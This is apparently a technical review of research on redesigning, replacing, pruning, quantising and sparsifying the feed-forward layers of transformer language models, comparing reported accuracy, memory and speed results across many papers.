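The hourglass's lead over the standard model falls from 0.038 nats to nothing as the models grow. Liao and colleagues suspect that larger models need a minimum of feed-forward capacity. The baseline may also have been weak at small sizes, since they searched over many hourglass shapes but used conventional settings for the standard model. Giving the standard model a narrower feed-forward layer and a larger d might have produced some of the gain at 113 million parameters.

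The hourglass paper reports no measured speeds. Its largest hourglass model has 20 blocks of width 2,848, and the standard one has 16 blocks of width 2,048. With ordinary attention, the hourglass model's key-value cache is therefore 74% larger, which would slow it down on long texts. This model is also barely an hourglass, since each block has only one narrow layer, with a hidden width 87% of d.

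### Multi-head layers

Zhang and colleagues' FlashMHF, whose memory-saving program was discussed earlier, also changes what the layer computes. Like attention, it splits each token's vector into heads. Each head has 128 numbers and its own small feed-forward networks.

1. A d × d matrix mixes the vector, and the layer cuts the result into heads.
2. Each head passes through several SwiGLU networks with a hidden width of 384.
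3. A small learned gate weights the networks' outputs and adds them up.
4. Another d × d matrix mixes the heads' results.

All the networks run for every token. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, d is 2,048 and each of the 16 heads has 15 networks, so each layer has about 43.8 million weights, compared with 33.8 million in a standard layer. Zhang and colleagues therefore used 20 blocks instead of 24 to keep the models the same size.

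A simpler version with one large network per head helped at 128 million parameters but no longer did at 370 million (a loss of 3.031 against 3.030). Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the hidden width growing with the model while each head stays at 128 numbers. Splitting each head's network into several small ones restores the usual ratio. This change lowered the loss by 0.016 nats at 370 million parameters and by 0.050 at 1.3 billion, after training on 60 and 100 billion tokens respectively of The Pile, a mixed text collection. The test text was a set of old books. They also tried a layer that reads its learned keys and values through softmax, much like the persistent vectors of Sukhbaatar and colleagues, and its loss was 0.30 nats higher than the standard layer's.

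This is the only one of these designs that shows a growing lead over a standard model of equal size as the models get larger, which is a good sign. The efficiency claims are weaker. On an H100 processing eight texts at a time, memory use fell by a factor of 1.4 for texts of 192 tokens and 3.3 for texts of 16,128 tokens, so the claimed three- to fivefold saving holds only for long texts. The new layer was 9% slower than the standard one on the shortest texts and about 8% faster on the longest. In these timings, too, Zhang and colleagues compared 20 of the new layers with 24 standard ones.

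### Continued fractions

Dhurandhar and colleagues removed the expansion altogether. Their layer first computes a gated vector z with two d × d matrices, in the same way as SwiGLU but without a larger hidden width. It then feeds z into "ladders" of the form

w₀ · z + 1 / (w₁ · z + 1 / (w₂ · z + …))

where each w is a learned vector and the divisions provide the nonlinearity. With L ladders of depth n, the layer has 2d² + L × d × (n + 1) weights. The gated layer it replaces in Llama has about 8d².

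Division is risky in training because the result becomes very large when the denominator is close to zero. Dhurandhar and colleagues keep the denominator's absolute value at 0.1 or more and compute the division as a difference of logarithms followed by an exponential. With this step, the GPT-2 version reached a perplexity of 17.1 on Wikipedia text, compared with 26.7 without it (lower is better).

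They also trained a control with the narrow gate but an ordinary output matrix instead of ladders. On GPT-2 XL, the ladders seem to matter a lot. The original model has 1.5 billion parameters and a perplexity of 18.3 on the Wikipedia test. The ladder version has 985 million parameters and a perplexity of 17.1. The control is the same size as the ladder version but has a perplexity of 27.7, which is 0.42 nats worse than the original. Wei and colleagues removed a larger share of their model and lost less than 0.1 nats, so the control may have trained badly for reasons other than its size.

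The results differ on the Llama model, which trained on 2 trillion tokens. The control, with 2.1 billion parameters instead of 3.2 billion, scored below the original on all eight benchmarks, by at most 3.1 percentage points. The ladders recovered part of the drop on every benchmark. The control trained as fast as the version with ladders, so the 30% rise in Llama's training throughput comes from the smaller matrices.

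### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

In an ordinary layer, each connection has one learned weight and each neuron applies a fixed function. A Kolmogorov–Arnold network, or KAN, puts a learned function on every connection, and each neuron only sums its inputs. If each function has eight learned weights, a layer with d = 1,024 and a hidden width of 4,096 needs 67 million weights instead of 8.4 million. Keeping the total at 8.4 million would mean shrinking the hidden width to 512.

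KANs drew attention in 2024 for good results on small scientific problems. Dhurandhar and colleagues note that they often take ten times as long to train as ordinary networks of the same size. The fairest test on language models so far is *Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks for Small Language Models* (2026), which compares designs trained from ten random starting points each on BabyLM Strict-Small, a benchmark with very little training text. The KAN variants differed from a plain feed-forward layer by less than one point on tests of grammar and basic world knowledge. The only reliable effect on the grammar test reversed on that test's supplement.

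The gated layers in that study did no better than the plain one either, although Shazeer had found a clear advantage for gating. The test may also have been too coarse to detect a small benefit from KANs. Still, KANs need more computation per connection, so they are worth using only if they bring a visible benefit, and nobody has shown one on text.

### Did these models lose facts?

If a transformer stores something like 2 bits per parameter, shrinking Llama from 3.2 to 2.1 billion parameters removes about 275 MB of capacity, a third of the total. None of these studies reports how many trivia questions its models answer correctly without help. The closest common test is ARC-Easy, the set of school science questions:

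| Design | Parameters, standard | Parameters, new | ARC-Easy, standard | ARC-Easy, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank, slimmer attention (Wei and colleagues) | 729 million | 464 million | 58.7% | 54.8% |
| Hourglass (Liao and colleagues) | 1,074 million | 1,074 million | 55.4% | 57.7% |
| Continued fractions (Dhurandhar and colleagues) | 3.2 billion | 2.1 billion | 77.0% | 77.8% |

The low-rank model loses about four points, again close to what a dense model of its size would score. The continued-fraction model loses nothing, but even the control without ladders scored 76.2%, so this test barely measures the effect of removing a third of the parameters. School science is common in web text, and a model should lose rarer facts first as it shrinks.

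Zhang and colleagues mostly tested common sense and reading comprehension. Both of their 1.3-billion-parameter models scored about 28% on OpenBookQA, the one test that relies on science facts, which is barely above the 25% expected from guessing among its four options.

Liao and colleagues tested their models on two trivia sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, but reported perplexity instead of accuracy. At 1,074 million parameters, the hourglass model was slightly worse on TriviaQA (1.422 against 1.408) and better on Natural Questions (1.272 against 1.311). Since both models had the same number of parameters, the capacity experiments would lead us to expect a near tie, even though the hourglass design moves almost half of the feed-forward weights elsewhere.

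## Can the feed-forward layers of a trained model be replaced?

Some feed-forward layers can be replaced if the model then gets more training to repair the damage. The strongest recent attempt removed 14% of a model's weights, which made it 6% faster but lowered its scores on the hardest maths tests by about nine points. Anyone who only wants a model that is cheaper to run will usually do better by keeping the feed-forward layers and storing their weights in 4 bits instead of 16.

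### Fit the new layer, then repair the model

To replace a layer in a finished model, researchers train a new one to imitate it. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) describes a two-step procedure, tested on Qwen3-0.6B:

1. Run text through the original model and record the residual stream just before and just after each feed-forward layer. Train each new layer separately to produce the second vector from the first.
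2. Put all the new layers into the model and train them together until its next-token probabilities match the original's. The attention layers and vocabulary tables stay fixed.

The second step is called distillation, with the original model as teacher and the altered one as student. Its loss is the KL divergence, the sum over tokens of

p_teacher · ln(p_teacher ÷ p_student)

which is zero when the two models agree. If the teacher gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the student gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.09 nats.

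Without the second step, small errors compound, because each new layer receives slightly wrong inputs from the ones before it. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) measured this effect in GPT-2 Medium, using for each feed-forward layer the single d × d matrix that best reproduced its outputs. Replacing any one of layers 4 to 15 with its matrix raised perplexity by at most 2.5%. Replacing all twelve raised it by 246%, whereas multiplying the individual increases together would give a rise of at most about a third. A further 300 steps of training reduced the increase only to 72%.

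### Eight layers of Qwen3-8B

Sehanobish, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rationally Linearized MLPs*, replaced the last eight of Qwen3-8B's 36 feed-forward layers. Their design separates the weights from the input. Suppose a neuron squares its match with a token. For a model of width 2,

(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)² = (w₁², √2·w₁w₂, w₂²) · (x₁², √2·x₁x₂, x₂²)

The first list depends only on the neuron's key, and the second only on the token. Call them Ψ(k) and Φ(x). The layer's output is then

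v₁ (Ψ(k₁) · Φ(x)) + v₂ (Ψ(k₂) · Φ(x)) + … = M · Φ(x)

where M is a single matrix that a program can calculate in advance from all the keys and values. Its size doesn't depend on the number of neurons, so the hidden width of 12,288 drops out.

SiLU is more complicated than a square, so Sehanobish and colleagues approximate it by 0.5t + 0.25t², where t is the match, plus a learned multiple of 1/(1 + t²), which stays bounded when t is large. Exact lists would be far too long at a width of 4,096, so they use random projections instead, which training then adjusts. M has 4,096 × 512 entries. Each new layer has roughly 5 million weights instead of 151 million, and its output can vary in only 512 directions.

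With so few weights, the result depends heavily on the repair. The researchers first trained the altered model for 64,000 steps on written-out solutions to reasoning problems. They then had it attempt about 40,000 competition problems eight times each, and kept about 87,000 correct solutions, plus a smaller set from science. Finally, they distilled the original model into the altered one on those texts. Using the altered model's own solutions lets the original correct it in situations it actually reaches. The researchers also added small LoRA adapters to the unreplaced layers so that those layers could adjust a little.

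| Test | Original | Eight layers replaced, before distillation | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 93.5% | 92.3% | 95.2% |
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 90.0% | 85.2% | 94.5% |
| OlympiadBench (maths and physics) | 69.9% | 63.8% | 69.0% |
| Minerva (undergraduate science) | 45.6% | 28.7% | 43.4% |
| MMLU (general knowledge exam) | 73.0% | not given | 71.9% |
| AMC 2023 (competition maths) | 83.0% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
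| AIME 2024 (harder competition maths) | 67.5% | 42.3% | 58.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 57.7% | 34.2% | 48.6% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 59.3% | 28.8% | 51.1% |

Sehanobish and colleagues describe the model as near parity with the original on reasoning and knowledge tests. That is fair for the first five rows, but not for AIME, where the model lost more than nine points. The size of the GPQA loss is unclear, because they also report a baseline of 56.1%. The extra maths training probably contributed to the gains on GSM8K and MATH500, since a layer that only imitates the old one should not beat it. That training may also hide some of the damage elsewhere.

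The loss before distillation grew with the length of the answers. The researchers fitted the rule

accuracy ≈ original accuracy × e^(−0.000032 · L)

where L is the typical answer length in tokens. At the 16,000 tokens typical of AIME 2025, the rule predicts that the model loses 40% of its correct answers, and it lost 41%. Each token carries a small risk of going wrong, and long answers accumulate it. But harder problems also have longer answers, so length may not be the whole cause.

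The best evidence on stored facts here is the MMLU score, which fell by only 1.1 points, compared with 3.4 and 7.6 for two rival designs with the same inference budget. However, the experiment changed only the last eight blocks, and tracing studies on GPT-type models found that the middle blocks mattered most for facts. Replacing the middle layers might lose more knowledge, and a trivia test without multiple-choice options would show the loss more clearly.

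### Why 14% fewer weights bought 6% more speed

The swap removed 1.17 billion of the model's 8.19 billion parameters. Throughput rose from 763 to 810 tokens per second, with 16 requests running at once, each with a 4,096-token prompt and 1,024 generated tokens.

At 16 bits, the chip reads about 15.1 GB of weights at each step and, in this test, an average of about 10.9 GB of key-value cache. The swap removes 2.3 GB of this 26 GB. If speed depended only on reading memory, the swap could raise it by at most 10%. The attention arithmetic, which the swap doesn't change, and the new layers' work probably account for the rest of the gap. For a single user with a short prompt, the memory limit would be 18%.

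Replacing more layers would raise these limits, but accuracy on AIME 2025 already falls from 52.3% with four layers replaced to 48.6% with eight.

### When one matrix will do

Balogh's single matrices can also replace a layer for only some tokens, keeping the original layer for those that need it. A small classifier, called a gate, uses the vector entering the layer to send each token through either the full layer or the matrix. The gate has only d + 1 weights. Balogh trained it on tokens whose loss was known with both the layer and the matrix, labelling the half whose loss rose least with the matrix as safe.

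In GPT-2 models, the gate sent 25% to 56% of tokens through the matrix and raised perplexity by less than 1% when one layer was changed at a time. Balogh estimates that gates in 23 of GPT-2 Medium's 24 layers would save 21% of the model's FLOPs, but gives no perplexity for that setting. This is the most important missing figure, because errors compounded badly when twelve layers were changed together.

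The gate identifies the tokens that can safely use the matrix only slightly better than chance (it scores 0.54 to 0.61, where 0.5 is chance). In a layer where using the matrix for every token makes the model 2% worse, using it for a random 40% of tokens should make the model about 0.8% worse. So the headline result mostly reflects how close to linear the middle layers of GPT-2 are. At 4 of the 23 layers, however, the gated version did slightly better than the original, which random selection would not explain.

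A fixed list of tokens that can skip the layer would not work either. Balogh found 221 tokens that seemed to need the full layer in one set of Wikipedia articles, but of the 149 that also appeared in other articles, only 47 still needed it.

The results are weaker in Pythia, another family of open models. In the smaller Pythia models, even the best gated replacement raised perplexity by 0.13% to 1.57%. In the largest, with 2.8 billion parameters, replacing the first layer with a matrix raised perplexity by 513%. Replacing any one of nine middle layers in that model raised perplexity by less than 4%, or by less than 1% with a gate.

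Balogh also argues that some of GPT-2 Medium's feed-forward layers are "actively harmful", because perplexity on Wikipedia text fell by 10.2% after four of them were replaced with fixed matrices and the rest of the model was trained further. The control undermines this, because with the same amount of extra training the unaltered model improved by 14.8% and the version with matrices by only 13.5%. A gated version improved by 17.3%, so there may be a small real gain. All the altered models got much worse at LAMBADA, which suggests that they had mostly become specialised in Wikipedia.

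The gate saves no storage, because the model has to keep the original layer and the matrix as well.

### Cutting neurons or whole layers

The simplest change is to delete a trained layer without replacing it. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) collects results on this. In a Mistral model, removing four feed-forward layers cut the MMLU score from above 0.6 to below 0.3, while removing twelve attention layers left it above 0.6. In a LLaMA model, removing eight feed-forward layers lowered average accuracy over several tasks from 0.682 to 0.619, while removing eight attention layers lowered it to 0.681.

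Comparing equal numbers of removed layers makes attention look easier to remove, since a feed-forward layer in these models holds about four times as many weights. But removing four feed-forward layers from Mistral hurt its score on a knowledge exam far more than removing twelve attention layers, which have a broadly similar total size. *SkipGPT* (2025), which trains a router to skip modules token by token, also skipped more attention than feed-forward computation.

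The pattern reverses in models that search for documents. *Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers* (2025) tested one that turns each text into a vector. Removing 16 attention layers reduced its scores on several datasets almost to zero, but removing 16 feed-forward layers left it moderately effective. A retriever has to gather the meaning of a whole text but has less need to recall information that the text leaves out.

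It is much safer to thin the layers than to delete them. Lim, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Structured Pruning for Reasoning Language Models via Attention-Preserving MLP Trimming*, removed about 1.5 billion parameters from Qwen3-14B in several ways and averaged the scores on AIME 2025 and GPQA:

| What they removed | Average score |
|---|---|
| Whole attention layers | 0.4% |
| Parts of attention layers | 0.7% |
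| Whole feed-forward layers | 8.8% |
| Neurons in feed-forward layers | 58.8% |

In this model, 1.5 billion parameters make up about 24 of the 40 attention layers but fewer than six feed-forward layers, which is why attention looks so much more important here than in the Mistral results.

LayerTrim needs no retraining. It scores each neuron by the average squared size of what it adds to the residual stream, then removes the lowest-scoring neurons from the blocks that change the stream's direction least. In one version, 14 layers kept 6,656 of their 17,408 neurons, which removed 16% of the model. The coding scores fell by about three points, but the GPQA score fell from 62.3% to 49.7%. The neuron scores came from 24 solutions to maths problems, so neurons that matter for chemistry or biology may have scored too low.

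### Keep the layer and store it in fewer bits

Quantisation keeps the layer's design but rounds its weights. In a common format, each group of 128 weights shares one 16-bit scale, and each weight is a small integer times that scale. With four-bit integers, this takes 4.125 bits per weight, including the scale, so Qwen3-8B shrinks from 16.4 GB to about 4.2 GB. The swap by Sehanobish and colleagues reduces it to 14.0 GB.

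Models keep most of their accuracy at 8 bits and usually at 4. *Towards Green AI* (2026) reports that 8-bit models mostly stayed within 2.5% of the original, with more variation at 4 bits. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) tested several rounding methods on reasoning models. On six reasoning tests, Qwen3-30B averaged 74.8% at 16 bits and 74.1% to 77.3% at 4 bits, depending on the method. Qwen3-4B averaged 72.5% at 16 bits and 70.7% to 73.2% at 4 bits, except with plain rounding to the nearest value, which cut its average to 61.2%. Most tests had only 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

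The next table compares the three approaches, but only roughly, because the models and test procedures differ. The 4-bit row leaves out plain rounding.

| Change | Weight memory saved | Speed of generation | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight layers replaced, Qwen3-8B | 14% | 6% faster | 57.7% → 48.6% | 59.3% → 51.1% |
| 18 layers trimmed, Qwen3-14B | 20% | about 20% faster | 72.2% → 56.7% | 62.3% → 42.8% |
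| 4-bit weights, Qwen3-4B | up to 74% | 20% to 40% faster | 76.7% → 70% to 80% | 70% → 63% to 68% |

However, Lian and colleagues found that quantised models often write longer chains of reasoning. At 4 bits, Qwen3-4B's chains were 5% to 12% longer with the better rounding methods, and one set of problems took 292 seconds instead of 285 even though the model generated text faster. At 3 bits, they were 24% to 292% longer, and the model's average score fell to between 45.7% and 67.1%.

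Quantizing to two bits is harder still. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that 2-bit Qwen3 models can repeat themselves in loops or run out of tokens before answering. Careful training can prevent much of this. In *ThinkBit*, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) shrank a 14-billion-parameter model from 29.5 GB to 3.74 GB, and its MATH-500 score fell only from 97.5% to 94.8%. They also warn that multiple-choice tests miss the damage. In a smaller model, leaving out steps of their method barely changed the average score on such tests but lowered the MATH-500 score from 43% to between 28% and 37%.

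Factual recall also suffers at 2 bits per weight, though less than multi-step arithmetic. *Any-Rate* (2026) reports results for Qwen2.5-3B on TriviaQA, with the model answering from memory. With the paper's own method, the score fell from 30.8% at 2.5 bits to 18.0% at 2 bits. Over the same range, the score on GSM8K arithmetic fell from 24.6% to 3.9%, while the score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell only from 66.3% to 58.8%.

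Quantisation and replacement can be combined, because the new layers' weights can also be rounded. But a replacement is worth training only if it improves on a 4-bit copy of the original model. Balogh acknowledges making no comparison with quantisation, and Sehanobish and colleagues compare their Qwen3-8B layers only with the original and two similar designs.

### Replacements made to be understood

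Some researchers replace feed-forward layers to find out what they compute, and accept a larger, slower model. A transcoder imitates the layer with a much longer list of features, of which only a few are active for any token:

f(x) = W₂ · TopK(W₁ · x + b₁) + b₂

TopK keeps the k largest entries, often 64, and sets the rest to zero. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognisable thing. For Gemma 3 4B, a transcoder with 262,000 features has about 1.3 billion weights, 17 times as many as the layer it approximates.

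A skip transcoder adds a matrix term, W_skip · x, which does the same job as Balogh's linear substitute, so the features only have to account for the rest. In tests on a small Pythia model, *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) found that this term improved the fit without making the features harder to interpret. In a mixture of decoders, each active feature has its own output matrix instead of one fixed vector, so what it adds can change from token to token. This should fit the layer more closely, but it makes each feature harder to summarize.

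*Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests whether transcoders find the right parts, using a model built so that each feed-forward output is a sum of a few known vectors. The transcoder's vectors were 52.6% more similar to the true ones than those of a sparse autoencoder, which uses only the layer's outputs.

The results for transcoders are less favorable in ordinary models, where the true parts are unknown. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared them with a simpler replacement that keeps only the original layer's most active neurons for each token and passes their output through one learned matrix. Transcoders reproduced the layer's output vector more accurately, but the simpler version changed the model's next-token predictions less. Some of what a transcoder captures therefore seems to have little effect on the model's predictions.

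Many of the learned features were also copies of single neurons. In the late layers of Gemma models, these copies made up 58% to 83% of all feature activity, with the highest share in the largest model. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders from different random starting points, most of the features that appeared in both were these copies. Even with a million features, only about 22,000 recurred, which is close to the layer's 20,480 neurons, counting positive and negative activation separately. This supports Geva and colleagues' view that individual neurons are meaningful units, at least in late layers and when they are strongly active.

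Transcoders pick up some things that single neurons don't. For 1,500 common two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature responded to the right phrase 76% of the time, and the best-matching neuron almost never did. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the original model represents such phrases as separate units or whether the transcoder creates them because it has so many features.

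## Can most neurons be skipped for each token?

Most neurons can usually be skipped for each token if the model has been trained for it. A ReLU neuron outputs zero when its input is negative, so a program can skip it without changing the result. Most current models use the SiLU function instead, which produces almost no exact zeros. Extra training can bring the zeros back, and several teams have raised their share to about 90% with little change in average scores. All the weights still have to be stored, and the time saved is modest when a GPU holds the whole model but larger on PCs and phones that are short of fast memory.

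### What a zero saves

Activation sparsity is the share of a layer's neurons that are zero for a given token. In a gated layer, the program has to compute W_gate · x in full, because only the result shows which neurons are zero. For each zero, it can then skip one row of W_up and one column of W_down. With sparsity s, the arithmetic falls by a factor of

3 / (3 − 2s)

which is 2.5 at 90% sparsity and can never exceed 3. In the classic layer with two matrices, the factor is 2 / (2 − s), and the limit is 2. To do better, a program has to guess the zeros without computing the matches, or the gate itself has to become cheaper.

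### Bringing the zeros back

One formula covers the common functions:

f(z) = z · sigmoid(βz)

where the sigmoid rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With β = 1 this is SiLU, with β = 1.7 it is close to GELU (another smooth function), and with a very large β it is practically ReLU. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2023), in *ReLU Strikes Back*, trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens with several values of β. The test scores were very similar, so the smooth functions had given up the zeros for little or no gain.

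They then swapped ReLU into two already trained models, Falcon 7B and Llama 7B, and trained them on another 30 billion tokens. Falcon, which has classic layers, reached 94% zeros, while Llama, which has gated layers, reached only 62%.

Later work made gated layers sparser. *ProSparse* (Song, Han and colleagues, 2024) added a penalty to the training loss, equal to λ times the sum of the neurons' absolute values, to favour leaving neurons at zero. Raising λ in stages gave LLaMA2-7B an average score of 38.5%, compared with 36.3% for a constant λ that reached nearly the same sparsity. *Turbo Sparse* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2024) applied ReLU to both branches of the gated layer, so a neuron is zero if either match is negative. If each match were negative half the time, independently of the other, this would raise the share of zeros from 50% to 75%.

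| Model | Change | Neurons at zero | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | ReLU | 94% | 66.8% → 65.2% |
| Llama 7B | ReLU | 62% | 68.4% → 67.1% |
| LLaMA2-7B | ReLU and a rising penalty | 89% | 38.0% → 38.5% |
| Mistral-7B | ReLU on both branches | 90% | 61.6% → 63.7% |

The Falcon and Llama rows use different tests from the other rows, so only the changes in score are comparable. The gains in the last two rows are not evidence that sparsity doesn't hurt accuracy, because those models were trained on about 89 and 150 billion extra tokens and the originals were not. Mistral's extra data included maths problems, and its score on school arithmetic rose from 40% to 51%, while its scores on two common-sense tests fell by one and three points.

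*Model Casting and Low-Parameter Gating* (Lomeli, Groudiev and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison by giving the dense baseline the same extra training. Its activation function is zero for negative matches and equal to SiLU for positive ones, so replacing SiLU with it changes the output only for negative matches. At each training step, λ automatically grows by 3% if the sparsity is below the target and shrinks if it is above.

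In a model with 0.81 billion parameters, the dense version had a loss of 2.145 nats, and the version with 89% zero activations had a loss of 2.160. A plain swap to ReLU gave almost the same loss (2.159) but only 76% zeros. The 0.015-nat increase for the 89% version is small, but the procedure is long, with more training after the swap than before it. Conversion lowered the average over 12 tests by 1.6 points for Qwen3-1.7B, which someone else had trained, and by 0.4 points for the team's own model.

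A model can also have ReLU from the start. *BitSparse* (2026) measured 93% zeros in Nemotron-H 8B, a released model that squares the output of ReLU, and found that this share was very stable from one batch of text to the next.

Skipping leaves every weight in place, so the model should be able to store as many facts as before. The little direct evidence supports this. On TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts stored in the weights, Mirzadeh and colleagues found that conversion changed Llama's score from 49.9% to 49.6% and Falcon's from 40.4% to 40.5%. Falcon's score on LAMBADA, however, fell from 74.5% to 69.2%. Conversion can also go wrong, as with an openly available ReLU version of LLaMA2-7B that scored 38.6% on MMLU, against 44.5% for the original and 45.5% for the ProSparse version. Better training data or more of it may explain the difference.

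### Guessing which neurons will fire

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Deja Vu*, tried to avoid computing the matches at all. They used OPT-175B, a ReLU model with 175 billion parameters, running on eight A100 GPUs. Standard search programs can find the keys that best match a token, but they took more than 4 milliseconds, while the whole feed-forward layer takes 0.2 milliseconds. So the team trained a small two-layer network for each layer to predict the active neurons, using activations recorded on 500 texts.

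Even a small predictor causes a delay if the layer has to wait for it. But in OPT-175B, the direction of the residual stream barely changes from one layer to the next (the cosine similarity is about 0.99), so the program can predict which neurons the next layer will need while the current layer is still running. Skipping about 75% of the model this way, including attention heads, caused no drop in average accuracy. Generation for a single user was 1.8 to 2 times as fast as with NVIDIA's optimized program.

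PowerInfer, a program for PCs, uses predictors and also keeps the neurons that fire most often on the GPU, leaving the others to the CPU. With the ProSparse version of LLaMA2-13B, it generated 8.7 tokens per second, compared with 1.9 for the original model in llama.cpp, a widely used program that computes every neuron.

For the 7B version, Song, Han and colleagues found that the predictors caught 93% of the active neurons and wrongly skipped the other 7%. The predictors also flagged about 25% of all neurons when only 12% were active, which roughly doubles the work. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) lists these errors, the need to train the predictors and the extra computation as drawbacks of this approach.

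### Why GPUs gain less

GPUs read memory in blocks, usually of 128 bytes, so picking single numbers out of a matrix wastes most of each read. Liu and colleagues solved this by storing each neuron's weights next to each other and combining selection and multiplication in one step. The combined program was up to four times as fast as a standard one. *La RoSA* (2025) stores weights the same way.

Arithmetic is harder to fix because GPUs are fastest at multiplying large dense blocks. NVIDIA's built-in support for sparse blocks covers only a fixed pattern in which two of every four entries are zero, according to *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (2026). A program that skips zeros in arbitrary positions has to use slower, general-purpose units.

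Researchers at Sakana AI and NVIDIA wrote new GPU programs for layers where most neurons are zero in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*. Dense GPU programs already split their output into tiles and compute them separately. The new programs also pack each tile's non-zero neurons together before writing them to memory, which avoids a separate pass over the data. The researchers trained models with ReLU and a mild sparsity penalty. In the 1.5-billion-parameter version, on average fewer than 30 of each layer's 5,632 neurons were active per token.

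With more than 99% of neurons at zero, the 2-billion-parameter model processed text 20.5% faster, trained 21.9% faster and used 17% less energy per token. At 0.5 billion parameters, training was 1.5% slower. The average task score barely changed, but the loss rose by up to 2%. If the loss was about 2.2 nats, that would be an increase of 0.04 nats, more than the increase from low-rank layers with 63% of the weights. Rare facts could be at risk here too, because the number of active neurons varies greatly between tokens. Pieces of web addresses activated the fewest neurons, and words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" were among those that activated the most.

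Programs that read only the active neurons save less on large batches, because they must read every neuron that any token in the batch needs. Lomeli and colleagues measured this in a 5.8-billion-parameter model with 90% sparsity per token. In a batch of eight unrelated prompts, only 59% of the neurons were unused by all of them. If the prompts' active neurons were independent, the share would be 0.9⁸, or 43%, so the prompts have more active neurons in common than chance would predict. Skipping 59% of the neurons cuts a standard gated layer's arithmetic by a factor of 1.65, compared with 2.5 at 90%.

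They also reduced the computation the gate needs by making W_gate the sum of a fixed matrix, with a single 1 in each row, and a low-rank product U · V. The fixed part takes almost no computation to apply, and the low-rank part takes about a fifth as much as the full gate, or less. At 89% sparsity, the arithmetic fell 5.8-fold, and the loss in the 0.81-billion-parameter model was 0.020 nats above the dense baseline. The best version of this design has to be used from the start of training.

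The measured speed-ups vary widely with the machine:

| Model | Neurons skipped | Machine | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B with predictors | about 75% | eight A100s, one request | 1.8 to 2.0 times |
| 2B model with a penalty | over 99% | H100s, large batches | 1.2 times |
| 5.8B model, standard gate | 90% | GPU, one request, feed-forward layers only | 2.1 times |
| 5.8B model, cheaper gate | 90% | GPU, one request, feed-forward layers only | 3.3 times |
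| 5.8B model, either gate | 90% | CPU, one request | 1.5 to 1.9 times |
| Mistral-7B, converted | 90% | desktop CPU | 2.1 times |
| Mistral-7B, converted | 90% | the same desktop with an 11 GB GPU | 4.6 times |
| Mixtral, 47B, converted | 97% | phone | 22 times |

Making the feed-forward layers three times as fast speeds up the whole model by less, because attention still takes as long as before. For Llama 3.1 70B and one short prompt, the feed-forward layers account for 82% of the bytes read, so the whole model would be about 2.2 times as fast. With eight requests at full context, they account for 23%, so the model would be about 1.2 times as fast, even if batching did not reduce the threefold gain.

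The largest speedups come from machines that cannot hold the model in fast memory. Mistral-7B takes up about 14 GB at 16 bits, more than the desktop GPU has. Mixtral at 4 bits needs about 23.5 GB and the phone has 24 GB, so the ordinary program was probably fetching weights from storage constantly. Mixtral is also a mixture of experts, which by itself leaves 75% of the feed-forward weights unused for each token.

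The baselines are also somewhat suspect. In *Sparsing Law* (2024), PowerInfer ran a 2.4-billion-parameter model at 41.8 tokens per second on a machine with an NVIDIA A800, against 10.2 for llama.cpp. At 16 bits that model is under 5 GB, so a chip that reads 2 TB per second could in principle generate about 400 tokens per second. Neither program came close, and the slower one may hardly have used the GPU. The fourfold speed-up is therefore weak evidence of what skipping neurons would gain on a well-tuned GPU server.

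### Neurons in a tree

Arranging the neurons in a tree avoids both the full gate and the separate predictor. The program computes the match of the root neuron, then moves to the neuron below on the left if the match is negative and on the right otherwise. It repeats this down to the last level. Only the neurons on this path contribute to the output.

A tree of depth D has 2^(D+1) − 1 neurons, and a path visits D + 1 of them. At depth 11, a token uses 12 of the 4,095 neurons, or 0.3%. *Exponentially Faster Language Modelling* (2023) built such layers into UltraFastBERT, a version of BERT. The ordinary BERT feed-forward layer has 3,072 neurons, each with a key and a value of 768 numbers, so it takes 4.7 million multiply-adds per token. The 12 neurons on a path take 18,432, or 256 times fewer.

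That ratio applies to the feed-forward layer alone. The paper leaves attention unchanged, on the grounds that attending to 128 tokens takes little more computation than a feed-forward layer with 128 neurons. This ignores attention's four matrices, which take as much computation as 1,536 neurons. With them included, the arithmetic in a block falls from the equivalent of 4,736 neurons to 1,676, so the whole model needs only about 2.8 times less arithmetic. An earlier paper, *Fast Feedforward Networks* (2023), timed tree layers in isolation and found that their running time grew linearly with depth.

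In April 2026, Sedghi and colleagues tested the idea in GPT-style models with many small trees side by side in each layer. At depth 4 a token uses 5 of the 31 neurons in each tree, and at depth 6 it uses 7 of 127.

| Model | Feed-forward layers | Neurons idle | Perplexity | Gap to dense (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | Dense | none | 23.8 | |
| 125 million | Trees of depth 3 | 75% | 25.9 | 0.09 |
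| 125 million | Trees of depth 7 | 97% | 29.4 | 0.21 |
| 1.3 billion | Dense | none | 15.8 | |
| 1.3 billion | Trees of depth 4 | 83% | 16.6 | 0.05 |
| 1.3 billion | Trees of depth 6 | 94% | 17.6 | 0.10 |

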